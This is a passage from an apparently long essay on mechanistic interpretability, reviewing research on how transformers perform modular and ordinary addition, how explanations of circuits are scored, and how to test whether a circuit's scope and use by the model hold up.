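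*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes other small transformers that start from the same circle but never multiply. They average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle (hence the *Pizza*). Both 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 give 2, but the average of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and the average of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. Each answer therefore belongs to a pair of opposite slices, and the network must determine which pair contains the average. This requires only absolute values, which simple neurons can compute easily. The method fails for numbers such as 3 and 9, whose average is the centre of the circle, where all the slices meet. A second circle, on which successive numbers are a different angle apart, can cover such cases.

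The two algorithms differ at this level of detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In one Pizza network that added modulo 59, a group of neurons used a circle that the numbers 0 to 58 go round 15 times. Each turn covers 59/15, or about 3.93, numbers, so a neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four places away. Each group gives high scores to a set of regularly spaced candidate answers, and only the correct answer scores highly in every group.

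Even in this textbook case, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the multiplication step inside their networks.

### How language models add ordinary numbers

Studies of plain addition in language models disagree about whether the models use an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, from the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to Llama 3 70B. It tested them on bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations, and used only problems that the models answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the main case, all numbers were between 0 and 1,000.

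They first used activation patching to find the heads and MLPs that mattered. A few attention heads bring the operands and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. To test this circuit they replaced everything outside it with averages and measured its *faithfulness*, which is how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model:

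*F* = (*N*(circuit) − *N*(nothing)) / (*N*(model) − *N*(nothing))

*N* is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer, and "nothing" means that every component is replaced by an average. The circuit averaged 0.96, but this doesn't mean it got 96% of the problems right. A circuit that always ranked the correct answer a close second would also score well.

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, a total of 3,200 over 16 layers. Around 45% of the neurons important for an operation were important only for that one. Most of the 3,200 responded to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first operand is even, or when the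 result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. The researchers inspected the neurons to list such pattern types, and a program matched 91% of the 3,200 to at least one type. They call the whole set a "bag of heuristics".

Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers removed all neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. They attribute the modest drop partly to the other heuristics that apply to the same problem. In the second, they used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons it would need, and removed only those. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns did not match. In the model Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions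 from early in training.

The bag's description is shorter than a table but longer than a rule. About 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum of at most 1,000, and a table of those sums would take about 5 million bits. If each of the 3,200 neurons takes 30 bits to describe, the bag takes about 96,000 bits, which is about one-fiftieth the length of the table and 4,000 times the length of "a+b". The figure of 30 bits is a guess that allows for two numbers up to 1,000, a pattern type and a strength. Unlike the table and the rule, the bag also makes mistakes.

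Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. They argue that the models use the Clock. They say a model represents a number by nine quantities: its size and two coordinates on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of 10 are 216° and 324°, which add up to a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The angles on the circle of 100 are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 but 36° apart on the circle of 10, so the circle of 10 can correct small errors on the circle of 100.

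To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on an addition problem and replaced the activations at the first number with those the helix formula predicts for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer to the new problem by 7.21. The real activations of the new number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial formula with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

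They also found that GPT-J could answer 80% of the problems using only 1% of its neurons, when they replaced all the others with averages. This result is one point on the curve that would settle jonsimon's objection, and it is evidence against the objection for plain addition in GPT-J. When they replaced the inputs of the 1% with values from fitted wave formulas, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

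But this explanation also lacks the central step. MLPs 14 to 18 take in the helices for *a* and *b* and output the helix for *a* + *b*, which MLPs 19 to 27 turn into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence of what the first group takes in and puts out, but they could not isolate the calculation in between, which they suspect uses trigonometric identities. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use, particularly in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

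In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does addition. They replaced its MLPs with a second network of 30 million *features*, artificial neurons that are easier to interpret, and mapped which features influenced which on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two paths. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

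The lookup feature also appeared in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method the researchers found. However, the second network is an imperfect copy, and the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

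### Can special cases add up to one algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that their models do not use a robust algorithm. But a list of special cases can be an algorithm if we can state briefly which cases there are and why they always suffice. The two paths in Claude meet this condition in principle. One estimates the sum, the other looks up its last digit, and the answer is the number that fits both. If the estimate is always off by less than five and the last digit is always right, exactly one number fits. The digit table takes only about 332 bits, because there are 100 pairs of digits and ten possible answers for each.

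There is also a reason why a network might have to split a simple rule into cases. Consider a neuron that becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. It can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the totals for the second two pairs add up to the same amount as those for the first two. The network needs intermediate cases, such as "the first number is near 2 and the second near 3", and can combine these in a later layer. (Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, so they can escape this particular constraint.)

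The bag of heuristics and the Clock may thus be partly the same thing, described at two levels. A neuron that responds to every tenth number looks like a heuristic about last digits when examined alone, but like part of a circle when examined with its neighbours. Someone who looked only at single neurons in the small networks trained on modular arithmetic could have reported a bag of heuristics too. Other neurons fit this account less easily, such as one that responds only to results between 150 and 180, because its response does not repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers.

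We could decide the matter by testing whether the short statement predicts the neurons and the errors. If Llama adds by size and last digit, removing every neuron that tracks last digits should leave answers of about the right size but with the wrong last digit. Nikankin and colleagues predicted which neurons a problem needs, but not which wrong answer the model would give without them. They also concede that the pattern types reflect what humans find easy to recognise. For now, their 3,200 neurons are a list of cases, with no proof or even informal argument that the list suffices.

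Models may not learn a general algorithm for multiplication. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that models instead learn shortcuts, starting with ones that depend on few input tokens and later adding more complicated ones. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, while a middle digit can depend on nearly all their digits.

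### What failure outside the tested range would show

A natural way to check for a lookup table is to test the model on numbers outside the range in which it does well. Failure there is weaker evidence of a table than it seems, because the adder may work but never receive the number in a form it can use. Llama 3.1, for example, reads every number up to 999 as a single token but splits 1,234 into several. Kantamneni and Tegmark found something similar inside GPT-J, whose representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. An eight-digit pocket calculator also fails on nine-digit numbers, even though it computes its answers rather than looking them up. The failure does limit the range over which anyone can claim that the module works.

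Researchers can learn more about how a model adds from the kind of errors it makes than from the fact that it makes them. A model that looks sums up in a memorized table should be right about sums it has seen and erratic on others, even within the familiar range. A model that estimates the size of the sum and looks up the last digit should be wrong by multiples of ten if its estimates get worse for large numbers. A model that only added modulo 100 would give 30 for 60 + 70. Researchers can write down these predictions before running the test.

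Errors within the range can also be useful. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristics on average, although the researchers had thought they might match too few. On these problems, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on the ones it got right.

Success on unfamiliar questions would be the best evidence that a network uses a rule, but it is hard to know which questions are unfamiliar. Researchers who train a small network on modular addition can hold back part of the addition table and test the network on that part. Nobody outside the company that trained a large language model can say which sums were in its training data, and a large collection of web text could easily contain all 10,000 sums of numbers up to 99. Questions about full dates, such as which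 date comes 287 days after 14 March, are a better test because few people have written down the answers.

### Putting a price on an explanation

Description length applies to explanations of a network as well as to the tasks it performs, and researchers have proposed two ways to measure whether an explanation is worth its length. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof of high accuracy that takes little computation.

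They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The explanation is simple. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and then copies whatever has the most weight. Gross and colleagues turned this account, in whole or in part, into 102 proof strategies. Three of them show the trade-off:

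| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its three paths and check each | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head ranks and copies numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The third takes 16 times less computation again but loses 25 points, although most people would regard the explanation behind it as complete. The loss comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which the irregularities combine to do the most harm, even if they mostly cancel out. One of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of just 0.0003% when it handled the irregularities more crudely.

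*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can score an explanation from any source for both accuracy and simplicity. But it would be a very strict test for a module in Llama, which has 32 layers. If a full account of a one-head network supports a guarantee of only 70%, an account of Llama's adder would almost certainly support no guarantee at all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside the paper, proposes assuming that the unexplained parts have no special structure unless someone points one out, which gives a best guess rather than a guarantee. For the same tiny transformers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs were.

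To compare such explanations, ARC adds up two costs in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Specifying that it is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit, and the total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits. Describing a pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that, so the total falls to 107.17. The AND and OR gates follow a pattern as well, which takes seven more bits to describe. With both patterns known, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the last gate computes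 "X or not X", which is always TRUE. This leaves nothing to explain, and the total is 23 bits.

The same accounting, applied to Llama's month sums, shows how much an imperfect explanation leaves unexplained. Without a rule, specifying the 144 answers takes 516 bits. Stating the rule (a+b)%12 takes 64. But Llama gets only 82% of the sums right, so the explanation also has to specify which 26 or so answers are wrong, which takes about 98 bits, and which answers Llama gives instead, which takes about 90. The total is about 252 bits, so the rule removes about half of the surprise. A researcher who could also explain the errors, for instance by showing that they usually fall on a neighbouring month, would reduce the total further.

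Surprise accounting also gives a clear answer to the objection that "it's only a lookup table". For ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total. Like description length, the total depends on the choice of language. The OR gate adds only one bit to the total because ARC considers just AND and OR gates there, and there is no such obvious list of alternatives for a real network. ARC has not yet turned the idea into a practical tool for large models. *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of the research programme, gives the current goal as predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on samples would.

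### Novelty and extraction as rival thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sets the bar by novelty instead. His Manifold question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…*, can resolve YES only if somebody finds a pattern or representation inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in AI and cognitive science in 2006. He will decide the answer himself. He argues that the AI of 2006 could not invent new jokes or hold a realistic conversation, so whatever allows language models to do so must be something that researchers did not yet know.

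He rules out stored facts in advance, since programmers could write down that the Eiffel Tower is in France long before 2006. He also rules out spatial coordinates, standard statistical methods such as linear regression, and learning algorithms already known in neuroscience. In May 2026 the question was still open, and traders gave it a 26% chance.

Date arithmetic cannot pass this test of novelty, because any correct account of how a model adds six months to August has to end in some way of adding months, and people have known how to do that for centuries. The account might involve an unusual encoding, but even addition by rotating circles is old trigonometry. vluzko's three examples, addition, decision trees and quicksort, also fail. Novelty is a different property from complexity, so a two-line trick that nobody had thought of would pass, while a search procedure from the 1960s would fail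 even though it could be a far more complex module than a date adder.

The Manifold question *Will researchers extract a novel program from the weights of an LLM*, by a user called Wetherill, requires a technique that translates some algorithm in the weights of a model with more than 50 billion parameters into an ordinary programming language such as C or Python. The program must run on a computer no more powerful than the one the model needs. Copying all the weights into a Python file doesn't count, but a program could qualify even if nobody understands it.

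Llama 3.1 8B is too small to qualify. Even if it were large enough, a researcher who studies its neurons and then writes (a+b)%12 by hand has not extracted a program from the weights. Nikankin and colleagues also examined Llama 3 70B, which is large enough, but they sorted its neurons into types and did not turn them into code. Wetherill's text set a deadline of the end of 2025. In February 2026 the page still showed a 27% chance and no resolution, but there had been so little trading that the figure is almost meaningless.

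## How wide a range of tasks should one module cover?

The task assigned to a module can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose some neurons in Llama supply the right month whenever the prompt has the form "six months after August", but do nothing for "It is August now. Which month will it be in half a year?" Those neurons handle one sentence pattern, so calling them a module for "month addition" overstates what they do. A module for "programming" or "language" would be too broad. Neither word specifies what the output should be for a given input, so no experiment could show that the module computes the wrong thing.

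### Does a circuit survive a change of prompt?

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts built from one *template*, a fixed sentence with gaps for the words that vary. In a much-studied task called indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On their account, the circuit finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one.

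Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts on which this procedure should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle, so that both names occur twice and discarding duplicates leaves nobody. In a further version, Mary occurs three times. For 200 prompts of each kind, they measured how far the score of "Mary" exceeded the score of "John". They did this for the full model and for the circuit alone, with averages in place of everything else:

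| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain because of how it was tested. Replacing all activations outside the circuit with averages cut the duplicate-detecting heads off from every name except the second "John". They could flag only John as a duplicate, so the circuit answered "Mary" nearly every time. In the full model, one of the heads involved divides its attention between the two names. A high score for an isolated circuit on new prompts is therefore not enough to show that its scope extends to them.

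Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts from scratch. They found all the original heads, with some extra connections from the added words. The overlap in connections was 92% when the name Mary appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. So the heads had a wider scope than the template Wang and colleagues used to find them, but the three-step description of their function did not extend beyond that template.

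The same heads can also serve a different task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the names task with one about colours in the larger GPT-2 Medium. One colour prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were common to both. Most of the heads that copy the answer were the same, but the signals guiding them came from different heads. In the names task, three "inhibition" heads signal which name not to copy, while in the colours task three other heads signal which object the question is about.

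GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that they behaved as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the two tasks share machinery, because the researchers designed the adjustment from what they knew about the names circuit. By contrast, they note that the circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater has essentially no heads in common with the names circuit in GPT-2 small.

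More recent papers disagree about how far reuse goes, even for a single task. In subject–verb agreement, the model has to continue "The keys" with "are" and "The key" with "is". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traces circuits for individual sentences in GPT-2 small and finds little overlap between templates. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that generalises. Intervening on it to switch the verb between singular and plural moved the model's preference 82% of the way for 13 new subjects and 85% of the way for 36 new pairs of verbs. Activations also transferred between templates, except that those from the simplest template did not work in the others.

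These results conflict less than they appear to, because one compares lists of important connections and the other checks whether a patch has the expected effect. Overlap between lists is a poor guide to scope, and the effect of a patch is more direct evidence. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) compares circuits for 13 relations between sentences, such as one sentence giving the reason for another. Any two circuits shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, but a higher overlap did not mean that one relation's circuit worked better for the other. Higher overlap did go with better transfer to other collections of text.

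Complete failure to transfer may be fairly rare. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits from one variant of a task on another, and seven of the 136 pairs of variants failed in both directions. But a circuit that transfers in only one direction still has a narrower scope than its name suggests, as the exception among the agreement templates shows.

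*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses arithmetic problems written in digits to locate a circuit, then measures how strongly the model engages it on the same kind of problem written in words. The model almost always gets the problem wrong when it doesn't engage the circuit, and may still get it wrong when it does, perhaps because something else fails, such as reading the number words. So a wrong answer in a new format isn't evidence against a module until someone checks whether the module was active.

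Two tasks can also appear to share a module when they share only an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that some heads carry over from symbolic problems to problems in ordinary language. But both kinds of problem have yes-or-no answers, so the comparison cannot show whether the shared heads weigh evidence or only help produce a "yes" or "no".

### Modules for whole domains

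Other researchers start with broad domains. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether abilities that rely on separate networks in the human brain also rely on separate neurons in language models. They tested six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The formal reasoning tasks include sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, short Python programs and sorting.

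For each task, the team wrote pairs of prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the importance of each MLP neuron as

importance = (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*M*/∂*a*,

where *a* and *a*′ are the neuron's activations on the original and the altered prompt, and *M* is the score of the original answer minus the score of the altered one. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the change and the answer depends on its response. The formula is a fast approximation to patching each neuron separately.

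They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. They then tested for selective damage. While a model worked on one task, they took the neurons that mattered for a different task and gave them the activations that belong to the altered prompt. The average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, was as follows:

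| Neurons taken from | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the domains are largely separate, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

Their controls address the concern that the neurons merely track what the prompts are about, since tasks in one domain share vocabulary. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while grouping them by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best. GPT-2 small, which fails the reasoning tasks, showed a clear grouping only for language, so the method doesn't find all four domains in every model. The result is more sensitive to the choice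 of cut-off. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

The size of the damage also depends on the intervention. Activations from the altered prompt push the model towards a particular wrong answer, which is harsher than only removing the neurons' contribution. In one of the models, using average activations instead reduced the loss in formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and in physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The damage was still selective, since other domains lost only about 0.6 points, but the model could evidently do most of the reasoning without these neurons.

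Even at face value, the result doesn't establish a "formal reasoning module". An overlap of 12.9% means that two sets of equal size share about 23% of their neurons, so more than three quarters of the important neurons differ between two typical tasks in the same domain. There is also no single function that returns the right output for both a syllogism and an unsorted list. Many smaller modules with some shared parts would produce the same figures. The finding still helps predict side effects, since an intervention on addition is more likely to harm Python than grammar.

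Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons of three small Qwen2.5 models, and 7,000 prompts, into *K* paired groups without choosing the domains in advance. They formed the pairs so that each group of neurons was unusually active on its own group of prompts. Their algorithm maximises the average activation within the pairs multiplied by a term that rewards groups of similar size. They then used another language model to suggest names, such as "Algorithmic Programming", based on the prompts that most activated each group of neurons.

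This is evidence only of selective activation, because they did not remove a group and check which abilities the model lost. The modules they report are cleanly separated because their method puts every neuron in exactly one group, which it would do for any network. They also chose the number of modules, *K*. With *K* = 10 there was one programming module, and with *K* = 20 it split into modules such as "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". The groups do contain information about the prompts, since a simple classifier given the average activation of each of 20 groups could tell which of seven categories a new prompt belonged to about 82% of the time. But an ordinary clustering method reached about 80%, so this test gives little reason to prefer one set of boundaries over another. The algorithm also penalises small groups, so it would almost never find something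 like Llama's 28 addition neurons.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked skills to architectural components of three Llama-type models. The resulting groups of skills did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition, which seems to conflict with the brain-like domains. Retraining only the components linked to a set of skills gave no clear gain in accuracy over retraining the same number of random components. However, the random components may have learned the skills during retraining, so this is weak evidence about where the skills were before. The two teams also worked with units of very different sizes.

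*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for separate parts within language. People with Broca's aphasia speak in fragments with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers searched for attention heads whose removal would make a model's output resemble one type or the other. The model retold Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and a classifier trained mainly on patients' speech judged the output. The search removed heads until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%, then restored any that weren't needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models, including attempts at a third target, aphasia of any type.

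The researchers claim to have isolated language functions to discrete circuits, but their own tests on other prompts contradict this. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers, but general damage carried over. The lesioned models typically got 4 of 15 short language questions right, compared with 8.5 before, and the probability of the right answer in two general-knowledge subjects typically fell to about 41% of what it had been. For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke lesions also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. The researchers themselves say that they attempted selective damage and found entanglement. Their lesions combine both errors of scope, because fitting a set of heads to one answer can't justify a name as broad as "grammatical fluency".

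They had more success with directions, which they calculated from the average difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. Adding a direction to the activations produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while the lesions in the same models produced it in 1 of 139. Averaging over many transcripts probably helped, since a quirk of one answer barely affects the average. Still, a direction that can make a model produce broken speech isn't necessarily part of how it normally produces grammatical speech.

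### What should a module be called?

A module's name has to accurately indicate its scope, because many readers will see only the name. Suppose one mechanism adds prices, hours and months. A researcher who studied only months might call it a date module. Someone who wanted to stop the model from calculating deadlines might then switch it off and unintentionally make its invoice totals wrong. The name would also wrongly suggest that the mechanism handles leap years, when it only adds.

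One possible rule is to name a module for the widest task on which it passes the tests. This works well for the names circuit. "Indirect object identification" is too narrow a name for heads that also pick out the colour of a pencil, so Merullo and colleagues describe part of the circuit as copying from a list of options. But only the part used in both tasks should get the wider name. The inhibition heads did not help with the colour task until the researchers intervened, so they should keep the narrower name for now.

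Taken literally, the rule would give the widest name to infrastructure such as the last layer. A module's scope therefore needs an outer limit, set by naming tasks that the model must still be able to do without the module.

The rule also fails if a set of neurons does two unrelated jobs. A set with one part for addition and another for French spelling would pass on both tasks, even though it doesn't perform a single computation. Patching between tasks can distinguish such a set from a module that covers a wide range of tasks. If one mechanism adds both months and prices, copying its result from "six months after August" (8 + 6) into a question about 5 + 6 dollars should move the answer from 11 towards 14. If the answer doesn't change, there may be two separate adders, or one adder that represents its results differently for each task.

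Finally, ordinary words such as "addition" cover more than anyone has tested, including decimals, negative numbers and sums with twenty digits. A better version of the rule is to name a module for the widest stated range over which one function predicts its results, provided that the network can still do tasks outside that range when the module is removed. "Adds whole numbers up to 24" is an awkward name, but a researcher can defend it. "Formal reasoning" doesn't qualify, because there is no function to state.

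### What a scope statement should contain

A short name can't carry all of this, so a researcher should write the scope out in full before running the final tests. For an adder like Llama's, the statement might look like this (the entries are illustrations, not results):

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Adds a starting position and an offset, before the total wraps round |
| Input range | Months, weekdays and hours, with offsets from 1 to 12 |
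| Formats | English questions, with the offset in digits or in words |
| Operations included | Counting forwards |
| Operations excluded | Counting backwards, the distance between two dates, turning 14 into February |
| Held-out tests | 20 new templates, and prices as a new kind of quantity |
| Tasks to be spared | Naming the month of a holiday, multiplication, predicting the output of a Python program |

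For each excluded operation, researchers should say whether the module failed on it or nobody tested it. Held-out tests should include entire unseen formats as well as new words in familiar sentences, because the agreement circuit's success with new subjects and verbs did not guarantee that it would transfer from every template. Changing one thing at a time also helps identify the cause of a failure. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this by separating changes in the number of items, their order, the wording and the form of the answer.

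The number of possible templates is endless, but researchers only need to test a sample. If a researcher draws 20 templates at random from a large, stated collection and the module passes on every one, they can be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 86% of the collection. The conclusion holds only for that collection, so the statement has to describe it.

The tasks that a module's removal is expected to spare should be closely related to the module's own task. In experiments by Han and colleagues, damaging the neurons for one formal task lowered scores on tasks in other domains by only 3 points on average, but lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32. Sparing grammar is therefore an easy test for an adder, and sparing multiplication or Python is a much harder one. At least one spared task should also have the same kind of answer as the module's own task. For example, if a model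 without its adder can still name the month of Christmas, removing the adder did not simply stop the model from saying "December".

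## What shows that the model uses the module?

Part of a network may be able to do a computation that the model doesn't use to get its answers. Researchers have five main ways to check whether the model relies on the part. They can decode information from it, remove it, run it without the rest, swap its contents between prompts, or edit its algorithm. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

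vluzko's example of a sorting module shows the difference. Suppose a prompt asks for the list 7, 2, 9, 4 in ascending order, and the model correctly answers 2, 4, 7, 9. A researcher claims that a certain part compares the numbers and works out their order, and that later layers write the numbers out in that order. (The model writes one number at a time, so the researcher has to repeat each intervention at every step of the answer.) The claim leads to these predictions:

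| Test | Result if the claim is true | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Decode each number's rank from the part | Success | Possibly success |
| Remove the part | The right numbers in the wrong order | 2, 4, 7, 9, or failure at simpler tasks too |
| Replace everything else that varies with the order | 2, 4, 7, 9 | The wrong order |
| Swap in the order from the list 3, 8, 5, 6 | 7, 9, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 7, 9, or 3, 5, 6, 8, or a jumble |
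| Reverse the part's comparisons | 9, 7, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 7, 9, or a jumble |

Researchers decode information by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. A successful probe shows only that the information can be recovered from the activations. The activations may contain the four numbers themselves, in which case the probe, rather than the model, could be comparing them. The model may also not use the information that the probe recovers. Saha and colleagues removed directions that predicted motion and colour well, and their networks lost almost no accuracy.

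Removal tests *necessity*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* measures it as

necessity = 1 − (score without the part) / (score of the full model).

If removing the part lowers sorting accuracy from 96% to 12%, necessity is 0.875. The model therefore can't do as well on the tested prompts without the part. But accuracy would fall just as much if the part only supplied the numbers to be sorted, so researchers should also check that the model can still repeat the list in its original order without it. The same survey defines *specificity* as the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on all the tasks tested. If removal lowers accuracy by 84 points on sorting, 4 on copying and 2 on arithmetic, specificity is 84/90, or 0.93. A researcher can raise this figure by leaving out closely related tasks.

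Running the part without the rest tests *sufficiency*, which the survey measures as the part's score divided by the full model's. On a question with two possible answers, a part that leaves the model guessing would still get about 0.5. *Normalised faithfulness* corrects for this by subtracting the score of an empty circuit from both, as in Nikankin and colleagues' formula. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses a version that compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

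*f* = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's. KL_cut is the same quantity with every connection cut, so *f* is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit. This version is stricter than comparing two answers, because a circuit could put the right answer ahead of the wrong one by the right margin and still give both far too little probability.

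A swap is harder to pass by accident. Sorting 3, 8, 5, 6 puts the first number first, followed by the third, the fourth and the second. If the part holds only this order of positions, copying it into the run on 7, 2, 9, 4 should give 7, 9, 4, 2. That answer is wrong for both lists, and a damaged model that shuffled the numbers at random would give it about once in 24 attempts. If the answer is 3, 5, 6, 8 instead, the part carries the finished list, and some earlier part may have done the sorting.

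Reversing the comparisons tests whether the researcher understands the part well enough to change what it does. As the first section noted, getting 9, 7, 4, 2 would not show that the part runs quicksort, but changing a single comparison could. If the researcher makes the part treat 9 as smaller than 4, quicksort could still return 2, 4, 7, 9. It picks one number, say the 7, and separates the others into smaller and larger ones, so it never compares 4 with 9. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list before combining them, would compare 9 with 4 and return 2, 7, 9, 4.

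A failed edit would leave the answer unchanged too, so the researcher should also test a comparison that quicksort does make. If the edit makes the part treat 7 as smaller than 2, quicksort should give 4, 7, 2, 9.

### The indirect-object circuit

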